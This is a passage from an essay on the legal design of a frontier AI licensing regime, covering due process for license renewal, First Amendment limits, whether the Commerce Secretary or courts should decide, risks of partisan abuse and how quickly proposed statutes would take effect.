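A developer's legal position also depends on what its license entitles it to. The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to, which can include a license already in use. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider such due process problems minor for a government approval system, but advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For an expiring license, the statute would also have to specify when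 the entitlement ends. If the law guaranteed renewal to everyone who met certain conditions, a developer that met them would have a strong claim to a hearing. If it guaranteed nothing after the end date, the claim would be weaker, but companies might hesitate to build products that depend on a license an official could decline to renew for any reason.

Free speech law raises a separate objection to licensing. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, and the text people create with a model, but not its weights. The question is unsettled, and a well-known case about licenses for encryption software never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper safeguards, and recommend clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, with the burden on the government.

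Letting permission lapse when the regulator doesn't reply would fit badly with those safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system, partly because a censor could block a film for a long time before any court ruled on it. If courts treated a model's answers as protected speech, a regulator that stopped a model by failing to reply could face a similar challenge. Giving officials a short deadline and requiring them to explain any refusal would be safer.

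### Who should decide?

The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to consult a new under secretary but could overrule that official. A developer could bring constitutional claims against a provisional order right away, but ordinarily could not challenge it in court on other grounds until a final order replaced it. A federal court in Washington would then hear the case quickly, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. A developer could lose up to 45 days of business before a judge considered whether the provisional order was justified.

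The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the Obernolte-Trahan bill, describes a different route, in which a state or federal attorney general could go to court if an independent verifier found a model too dangerous to release. Involving a judge from the start makes it harder for officials to abuse the process for political ends. It may also be slower, and judges have little experience assessing what a frontier model can do.

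The Center for American Progress is particularly worried about abuse. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use the latest models before an election. The center accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. Annual renewals would create more occasions for favoritism than a single approval before release, so publishing the reasons for each decision would matter more.

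Courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance, so a licensing system needs a new statute. Even with one, Mark and Scher fear that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act draft would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.
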